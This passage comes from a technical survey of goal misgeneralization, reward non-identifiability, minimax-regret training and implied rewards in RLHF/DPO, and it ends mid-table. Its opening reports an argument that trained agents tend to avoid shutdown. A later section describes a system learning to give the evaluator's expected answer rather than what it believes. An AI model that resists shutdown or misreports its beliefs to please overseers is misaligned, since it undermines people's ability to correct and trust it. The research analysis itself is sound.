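The definition doesn't specify which goal in the set the agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar add the assumption that it is drawn uniformly at random, and argue that a trained agent is then likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Suppose the agent can either shut down or go to any of nine rooms and stay there. All rewards are zero or more, and none of these states occurred in training. If a goal in the set makes shutdown optimal, it must assign shutdown a higher reward than any room, because the agent would collect a room's reward repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with one room's reward gives a goal for which staying in that room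 is optimal. The new goal is still training-compatible, since the swap changes nothing that training covered. There are nine such swaps, so among goals that arrange the same rewards differently, at least nine lead the agent to avoid shutdown for each one that leads it to shut down, and a goal picked at random would lead it to avoid shutdown at least 90% of the time.

The 90% figure depends on the random pick, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. Experiments suggest that training is more selective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, using more than 100 sequences of tasks, and then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. A single score per object predicted which object an agent would favour in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly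 coherent preferences. Across agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The favoured feature evidently depends on the set-up, but neither result looks like a random pick.

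### Why a high training score is not enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what training guarantees without assuming anything about how training selects a policy. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. Each maze is one situation, and the mouse can see the whole maze.

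A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, which is the first section's inclusion test. One example is a maze with the cheese in the corner. A maze is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse could go to the corner, stay there and earn no true return.

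Let α be the share of C-distinguishing mazes in training and β the larger share after deployment. All other mazes are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than β·C.

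The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every maze and, in doing so, loses more than C in each distinguishing maze. By definition, it loses nothing in the other mazes. It loses at most 1 in a distinguishing maze, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, the shortest path to it always takes 20 steps, and γ = 0.999. A mouse that takes the shortest path earns 0.999¹⁹ = 0.981.

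| Mouse | Cheese in corner (99%) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the cheese | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Reaches the cheese ten steps late | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Goes to the corner and stays there | 0.981 | 0 | 0.971 |

The slow mouse and the mouse that ignores the cheese have the same training score to three decimal places. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the slow mouse still scores 0.971 and the other scores 0.

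The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often. It also depends on training being inexact. With ε = 0, any positive share of distinguishing mazes would be enough to rule out the wrong goal, because a policy with the best possible average must be optimal in every maze that ever occurs. In the example, the corner-seeking mouse is ruled out once ε is below its average loss of 0.0098.

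### Training against the worst case

Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mix of mazes with an adversary, which looks for the mix where the agent's regret is highest. The agent tries to make that worst case as small as possible:

```
minimise over policies π:   max over mixes Λ of  regret(π; Λ)
```

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the same situations.

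1. The mouse sees the maze, so a single policy can take the best route in each one. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε, even under the adversary's worst mix.
3. The mix in deployment is one that the adversary could have chosen, so regret there is at most ε too.

The slow mouse has a worst-case regret of 0.01, compared with 0.98 for the corner-seeking mouse, so a criterion that accepts the first can easily reject the second. The theorem bounds regret directly, so nobody has to identify the learned goal or guess the proxy in advance. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of optimal under every possible mix is within ε of minimising worst-case regret.

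The guarantee requires that training can generate the distinguishing situations, for example in a simulator. Turner doubts that agents ever try everything, and a similar doubt applies to whether designers can produce every situation the agent will later meet. The reward must also be correct in those situations, although designers may never have thought about them. Finally, optimisation must nearly succeed for both the agent and the adversary. If the adversary's mix falls short of the worst case by up to η, the bound on regret grows to ε + η.

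The proof also assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. The best defence against the adversary is to toss a coin, which leaves a regret of about 0.5. The criterion then allows that much regret in every maze, including ordinary ones where the mouse could do perfectly. A mouse that tossed a coin in those ordinary mazes to decide between the corner and the cheese would pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the criterion to deal with this.

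It matters that the adversary maximises regret, because one that simply minimised the agent's return would choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese and every policy earns 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, these mazes made up about 80% of its selection for most training mixes, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. No policy has any regret in an unsolvable maze, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing one.

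### How well does it work in practice?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three maze environments on a 13 × 13 grid, training neural networks for 200 or 400 million steps. In practice, an adversary can only approximate the worst case. The simpler adversary in the experiments drew random mazes and replayed those with the highest estimated regret. A stronger one, ACCEL, also edited these mazes to create similar ones. The researchers either calculated regret from the exact best route or estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze minus its current average.

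The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing mazes that each method needed for the intended behaviour:

| Environment | Proxy goal | Fixed mix | ACCEL with exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | go to the corner | 10% | 0.001% or less |
| Cheese usually on a dish | go to the dish | 1% | 0.001% or less |
| Chests that need keys | collect too many keys | 10% | 0.001% or less |

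The smallest positive share tested was 0.001%, or one maze in 100,000. More training on the fixed mix helped only a little. At low shares in the dish environment, 1.5 billion steps on the fixed mix worked less well than 200 million steps with most of the adversaries.

Few real tasks allow an exact calculation of regret, and the methods that relied on estimates were less reliable. In the environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on the fixed mix. The distinguishing mazes there had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return by chance. The adversary estimated regret from the agent's best past return, and so underestimated it. Even where a method mostly worked, some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

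Replaying mazes could not help when the training mix contained no distinguishing ones. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

Sometimes much less variety is enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. No theorem here predicts that result, because most of those positions never occurred in training. The result may also not be typical. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese appeared within a region around one corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

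### When no available situation separates the goals

Minimax regret can't help if two goals agree in every situation that training can produce. In the example with Hall, an agent that only wants to avoid Left has no regret in either room where training can start. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

They define an agent as a rule that produces a policy for each distribution of situations. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal for every distribution, including ones that arise when someone changes how the environment works. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to some objective, if its policy is optimal for that objective on each distribution in the set. Their lemma has three premises:

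- the training objective U and another objective U′ have exactly the same optimal policies on every available training distribution;
- on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly by U;
- as far as the developers know, training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions.

Training may then produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for U′ on every distribution. By the first premise, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so by the third premise, training could produce it. By the second premise, it performs very badly on U in some distribution outside training. If U is the training reward and U′ is the penalty for ending a step in Left, this is the agent that stays in Hall.

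The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Friedl and colleagues call indifference: developers can't rule out any of these agents. This is weaker than assuming that training picks one at random, because it assigns no probabilities. The argument therefore shows only that developers can't be certain of getting the intended goal, not that failure is likely. A training method that always favoured the intended goal would be safe, but its developers would need some way of knowing that it did.

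Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to training an AI system to report honestly what it believes. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the system is rewarded for matching the labels. Every training label is right, but some code outside the training set contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" have the same optimal policies in training but different ones on code with these subtle bugs. Training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce a system that predicts the engineer's verdict.

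An adversary that generated code with subtle bugs would not solve this problem, because the engineer would mislabel that code. Training could cover these situations, but the reward in them would be incorrect, which breaks an assumption of the minimax-regret guarantee. The adversary could even make things worse, because Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the environment, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answer rather than the one it believes.

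### What else could break the tie?

If several goals agree on all training behaviour, that behaviour can't show which one an agent has learned, but other information might, such as which goals the training method tends to produce. In the dish environment, the network normally received the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When it received each just once, even training on the fixed mix was fairly robust with few distinguishing mazes, so the repeated input had made the proxy more likely to be learned. Brown and Young fit a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks. If such a model were reliable, developers would no longer have to assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training behaviour, though the evidence so far comes from small mazes.

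Developers could also look inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a system's internals as future work. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a small example in which the policy is a decision tree that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of the grid and the lava was always in the same place. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task of reaching the goal, and later tests with the goal and lava elsewhere confirmed this. The agent got stuck in those tests, which by the standard of Langosco and colleagues looks more like a loss of skill than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

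An agent can also learn from new situations without receiving any reward in them. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin was not at the end, but received no reward information there. It went back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin is not always at the end, but not which of the two the designers care about, so the learning method has to supply that preference in some other way.

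A person can supply the right goal directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on describing the task to the agent in words, and on agents that ask an expert in unfamiliar situations, with some penalty for asking. Asking would tell the agent the right goal in Hall, which looks like nothing it has seen. The agent would find it harder to know when to ask in a maze that differs from the training mazes only in where the cheese is.

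## What if the agent does not choose the way the theory assumes?

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs a rule that connects the two. So far, the rule has been that the agent is optimal or soft-optimal. Real agents may follow neither rule exactly, and sometimes nobody knows what rule they follow. In this section, the learned goal is the reward an observer infers using a rule that may be wrong.

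Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the agent's rule for choosing actions a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Suppose an observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove this with the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

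All of these pairs produce an agent that moves out of Left and stays in Right:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 1 for staying in Right (the training reward) |
| Minimises the return | −1 for staying in Right |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving out of Left, 1 for staying in Right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving out of Left, −1 for staying in Right |
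| Ignores the reward | anything |

The second pair works because the worst plan under −R is the best plan under R. Watching the agent in a second environment, which exposed the shaped reward earlier, can't rule out this pair, because an agent that minimises −R acts like one that maximises R whatever the dynamics and the discount factor. The same is true of soft-optimal agents, because changing the signs of both the reward and λ leaves every probability the same.

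Choosing between R and −R does not change the predictions of this agent's behavior, but it matters when someone else acts on the choice. Suppose a helper concludes that the agent wants R and stays in Right on its behalf, but the agent's reward is really −R. The helper gets a return of −2 when it could have gotten 0. Its regret is therefore 2, which is half the largest possible regret when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

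### Why simplicity does not settle it

The planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so one might hope to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
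2. The last three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". They are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes a few more characters, so R and −R come out about equally simple.
4. For a human, the pair we would consider correct is probably more complex than these. It has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details.

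The last step is a conjecture about people. If an artificial agent maximises a simple reward, the correct pair may be about as simple as any other, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over the contrived pairs or its own negative.

The comparisons also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest code, but one would need to know the correct pair in advance. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the argument still fails if running time is counted as well as length.

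### What else could separate the goal from the planner?

People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Their paper calls these normative assumptions. A weak one, that agents do better by their own reward than they would by acting at random, is enough to reject the minimising agent. −R fails this test because, from Right, the observed agent gets −2 under −R, while random choices would get −0.75. The assumption does not reject the pair that rewards each observed action.

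Some researchers have built known human biases into the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists models of people who discount the future unevenly or dislike risk. It also reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

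Evidence from inside the agent can also help identify its goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls, although her opponent Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. The action is the same either way, but a program for Alice that computes her chances from the cards differs from one that computes them from Bob's behaviour. This only works if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, which is much harder to check in a brain.

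The ambiguity does not arise for some artificial agents, because we know their planner. A tabular Q-learner, for example, is programmed to take the action with the highest entry in its table for the current state.

### Which errors in the rule are harmless?

Suppose an observer has a rule that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when this is good enough. Let f be the rule the observer assumes and g the rule the agent really follows. Choose a standard for two rewards to match, such as having the same optimal policies. Then f is robust to g if

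- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the inferred reward R₁ matches the true reward R₂;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ match, so the inference would work if the rule were right;
- every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too;
- f and g are different rules.

The results depend on the standard for a match and on the rule by which the agent chooses actions. One common rule, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the ordinary optimal Q-value. Unlike in soft-optimality, Q includes no bonus for future randomness.

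| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any true rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | wrong λ, and others that are hard to describe simply | wrong λ |

Suppose the agent chooses the best action nine times in ten, however much is at stake. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the best action is better than the other by log 9 ≈ 2.2 in both rooms. A penalty of that size for ending a step in Left fits this exactly. The agent's true reward is 1 for staying in Right, so the two rewards have the same optimal policy, as the theorem guarantees. They rank some other policies differently because the agent's mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern.

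The optimality rule tolerates no error, even if the observer sees every optimal action. The third condition implies that any policy g(R₂) equals f(R₁) for some R₁. The first condition then implies that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies, so f(R₁) = f(R₂). Therefore g(R₂) = f(R₂) for every reward R₂, and the two rules are the same.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that it can change which policies are optimal, but they expected a small error to have a small effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the effect can be large however small the error is. They replaced "match" in the definition with a STARC distance of at most ε, on a scale where 1 means opposite rewards. If a rule ignores potential shaping, any error in the discount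 factor allows a distance of at least 0.5, unless the agent's actions have no effect on its environment.

The two rooms show why. The soft-optimal agent has γ = 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. One reward that fits the behaviour is within about 0.02 of the training reward in every entry. So does that reward after potential shaping, which the observer considers harmless. With a potential of 200 in Left, shaped using γ = 0.51, the options look like this:

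| Plan | Return at γ = 0.51 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From Left: stay for ever | −200.0 | −196.0 |
| From Left: move to Right and stay | −199.0 | −199.0 |
| From Right: stay for ever | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| From Right: move to Left and stay | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The best plan is to go to Right under the assumed discount factor, but under the true one it is to go to Left, which earns no training reward. The shaping terms cancel only if the shaping and the planner use the same discount factor. Here the two differ, so each step that ends in Left leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 200 = 2.

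Getting the dynamics wrong causes the same problem when rewards can depend on the next state. The earlier door is an example, because its rewards for success and failure cancelled at only one probability of opening.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. If the training reward is multiplied by 0.01, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 0.587 stays in Right 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% under the opposite reward. A few hundred observations couldn't reliably distinguish these two agents. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping.

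These worst cases occur only if the observer picks an unlucky reward from the many that fit. A limit on the size of the rewards would exclude the potential of 200. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards, but the true reward must remain among them. According to their longer paper, Chan and colleagues also found in experiments that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors.

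### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Suppose an agent in Left always chooses to stay. It may like Left, or it may want to be in Right but mistakenly believe that the door is locked. If it never tries the door, it will never discover its mistake. In that case, an observer who assumes that the agent knows the dynamics would infer the wrong goal.

We can often guess an animal's goal. A dog near unattended food probably wants it, so we can infer from its actions whether it thinks anyone is watching. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both goals and beliefs, so many combinations of the two could explain their actions. If we know the goal, we can use the theorems on extracting world models to recover many of the beliefs.

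Knowing an agent's goal, and that its beliefs about training are accurate, may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) identify which decisions an observer can still rule out. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training.

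In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A cures half of them and B cures all of them. Now suppose that a second drug brings every patient to that level. Training shows nothing about how the other 60% would respond, so the system might believe that a treatment would cure all of them or none:

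| Treatment | Cures already known | Possible belief about total cures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of all patients | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% of all patients | 40% to 100% |

The system may therefore believe that B is better by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two thirds of patients had the level in training, with the same cure rates, B would still be better even under the belief most favourable to A, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A.

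Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions. The table shows how far B might fall short of A in the system's view:

| What the observer assumes | Largest possible shortfall of B |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about training are exact and the goal is known | 0.40 |
| Beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | 0.55 |
| The goal is a proxy that counts at least 90% of cured patients as cured | at most 0.64 |
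| The goal may be unrelated to cures | 1 |

The last row gives no information, since no shortfall can exceed 1. So bounds on behaviour can still hold when the learned goal doesn't exactly match the training objective, if the observer knows roughly how the two are related. The observer must also know what will change. If the system learns that its patients will be different but not how, no decision can be ruled out. Watching the agent in several training environments narrows the bounds.

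### Can anyone measure a goal?

So far we have assumed that there is a correct goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure, partly because an observer has to decide how specific a goal is. They also doubt that looking inside the agent would reveal its goal, because the same goal can be implemented in many ways and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow.

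To test whether a network's goal can be read from its weights, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that this may be due to the kind of classifier they used. The networks were also simple classifiers themselves, not agents.

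The main alternative treats a goal as a predictive description. On this view, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an agent has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. For a candidate goal, they consider soft-optimal policies with every level of competence β and find the one that best predicts the agent:

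```
score = max over β of  E[ log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions) ]
```

For several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms. A score of 0 means the goal predicts no better than chance. With one choice between two actions, the maximum score is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

In their example, a mouse goes left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that action a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. The same formula can compare two candidate goals:

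| Mouse | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "be on the left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

This answers part of the objection. If there is no cheese, every mouse scores 0 for getting it, because no action affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally directed towards the cheese. But it seems more natural to read a score of 0 as a lack of evidence for the goal. The more specific goal "get this cheese" scores the same as "get any cheese" until someone offers the mouse a different piece. On the predictive view, they are different goals only if they lead to different predictions.

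The score still depends on which variables the observer allows a goal to refer to. Without a restriction, every reward function is a candidate, and any fixed habit gets the maximum score because one of them rewards exactly what the agent does. The calculation also assumes a single agent. When Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows.

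A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a measure by Everitt and colleagues that first tests an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best those abilities allow. Arghal and colleagues report that in language models this measure is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks. They also note that language-model agents are unlikely to meet the conditions, such as perfect generalisation, under which experiments like Amin and Singh's can identify a goal.

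Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and two observers who agree on the variables and candidate goals will calculate the same score. The remaining dispute is whether a successful description reveals anything real about the system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful, or even indispensable for explaining it, that is good evidence that the system is an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard object that several descriptions may each predict well in their own context, so predictive success can't establish which one is the goal.

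The last row of the mouse table has the same problem as R and −R. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly for wanting it as a mouse that always gets it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but only by assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of normative assumption can't be inferred from behaviour.

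## How much of this holds for neural networks and language models?

The result about soft-optimal policies carries over most directly to language models, because a standard way of fine-tuning these models has a soft-optimal policy as its exact solution. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already produce text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it without drifting far from its starting point. In this section, the learned goal is the implied reward.

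### The reward implied by fine-tuning

The prompt x acts as the state and a complete answer y as the action. The task ends after one answer, so there is nothing to discount. For each prompt, training maximises

```
E[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the language model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

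```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward. This gives r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x).
2. Put this expression in place of r in the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

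The first step also recovers the reward from the trained model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with equal reference probabilities, and β = 1:

| Answer | Reference | Reward | After training | β·log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.62 |

The last column differs from the true rewards by β·log Z(x) = 0.62 in both rows, so the difference between the two answers' rewards is still exactly 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same policy. One number per prompt therefore remains unknown, much as Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues leaves one number per state unknown. The missing number is harmless if the model answers once and doesn't influence its prompts. In a long conversation, each answer affects the next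 prompt, so a bonus for reaching certain prompts could change which answer is best.

Rafailov and colleagues use the formula to train a language model without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), assumes that people choose between two answers the way the noisy judge described earlier does, with probabilities that depend only on the difference between the answers' rewards. The unknown term cancels in that difference, so DPO can adjust the language model until its log ratios predict people's choices.

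For the log ratio to return the training reward, four conditions must hold:

- training has found the exact optimum;
- the reference model gives every answer a positive probability;
- the prompt in question was part of the training objective;
- the observer knows β and the reference model.

If a condition fails, the calculation still gives an answer, because some reward always fits, as one did for a Q-table of random numbers. For example, if training had stopped when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the log ratios would differ by 0.41, and the model would be exactly optimal for rewards that differ by 0.41.

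### What a real network does to these conditions

A network can't set the probability of each answer separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. It may therefore be unable to represent the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, even with pass-or-fail rewards, the best policy the network can represent may be very different from that optimum.

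Suppose a network can't distinguish two kinds of prompt, so it must give the first answer the same probability on both. The first answer's true reward is 1 higher than the second's on one kind of prompt and 2 lower on the other. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the network does best when the difference between its implied rewards equals the average true difference. If three quarters of the training prompts are of the first kind, that average is 0.25, and the implied reward favours the first answer even on prompts where it is worse. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is −0.5, and the implied reward favours the second answer on both kinds. The same problem arose when rooms shared entries in a Q-table.

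Language models give every possible answer some probability, so the second condition holds in theory. But a model learns only from the answers sampled during training. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The exact optimum would give the rare answer 2.2% of the time. A training run that samples 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of never producing that answer, and if it never does, the answer's implied reward stays at 0.

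Prompts outside training are the hardest case. If the model were a table with a separate entry for each prompt, training would not change the entries for untrained prompts, and the implied reward for those prompts would be zero. A network's answers to untrained prompts do change, because they depend on the parameters that training adjusts. The derivation doesn't determine how they change, since the objective contains only the training prompts. Minimax-regret training could add prompts on which the model does badly, but only ones that the adversary can generate.

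### Theorems that cover networks

Some recent theorems do prove a match for networks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) considers the reward behind people's comparisons, and shows that RLHF and DPO can both recover the optimal policy if

- the reward model can represent that reward exactly;
- the language model can represent the optimal policy exactly;
- the optimisation is exact.

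*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) explains that when the network can't represent the reward, DPO finds the closest reward that the network can represent. Which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some preferences or earn a lower average reward than the reference model. Developers don't know the reward behind people's comparisons, so they can't check directly whether their network can represent it.

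These results don't address how a network treats answers it has never seen. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study that question for two kinds of reward model built on the same network. An implicit reward model uses the log ratio above. An explicit one adds a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the hidden representation, the list of numbers in which the network encodes a prompt and answer. Their theorem assumes that

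- the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns;
- every training answer is a single token, meaning a word or part of a word;
- each kind of model is able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- the model learns by gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size.

Both models then learn to rank every training pair correctly. On pairs of single-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit model is exactly 50% accurate. The last layer of a language model has a separate row of weights for each token, and training on a comparison between two tokens changes only those two rows. The relative probability of any two other tokens stays the same as in the reference model, so their implied rewards are tied.

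An explicit model uses the same weights for all answers, so it can generalise. If the weights that separate good from bad training answers by the widest margin rank a new pair correctly, the model eventually will too. This is closer to the desired guarantee because it covers unseen answers, but it requires hidden representations in which new good answers differ from bad ones in the same way as in the training data.

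Razin and colleagues then tested four language models without keeping the representations fixed. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four phrases that express agreement over four that express disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Making one phrase more likely can make others that could appear in its place less likely, including those with the same meaning. When the subject changed instead of the wording, for example from general chat to maths or code, implicit models did at least as well as explicit ones.

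Another experiment shows that a model can have a good implied reward and still earn almost no reward. Razin and colleagues trained a network to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log ratios were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the network never produced a correct route itself. The log ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become, and even a large increase can leave the answer very rare. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β = 1, a model that is correct once in a billion attempts before training should be correct 2.7 times in a billion afterwards. That is the exact optimum of the penalised objective, although the model earns almost none of the available reward.

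### Inferring rewards from trained language models

Researchers have tested whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover a reward from a language model's outputs. They fine-tuned a model on a known reward, inferred a reward from its answers, and compared the two.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used two small models, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They fitted a reward, linear in a model's hidden representations, to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text by a margin. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, also assumed a linear reward, but estimated a probability distribution over its weights and updated that distribution over five rounds of data. They tested rewards for helpfulness and for avoiding toxicity.

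Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained a separate network to pick out which of five answers came from the fine-tuned model, when the other four came from the original model. Ideally, the network scores each answer by log(π/π_ref) plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. The method therefore estimates the formula above from samples, without access to either model's probabilities. They repeated the test with five reward models.

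| Study | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of the recovered reward | Result of training a new model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 and 410 million | 84% and 89% of sentences classified correctly | about as toxic as with the original reward |
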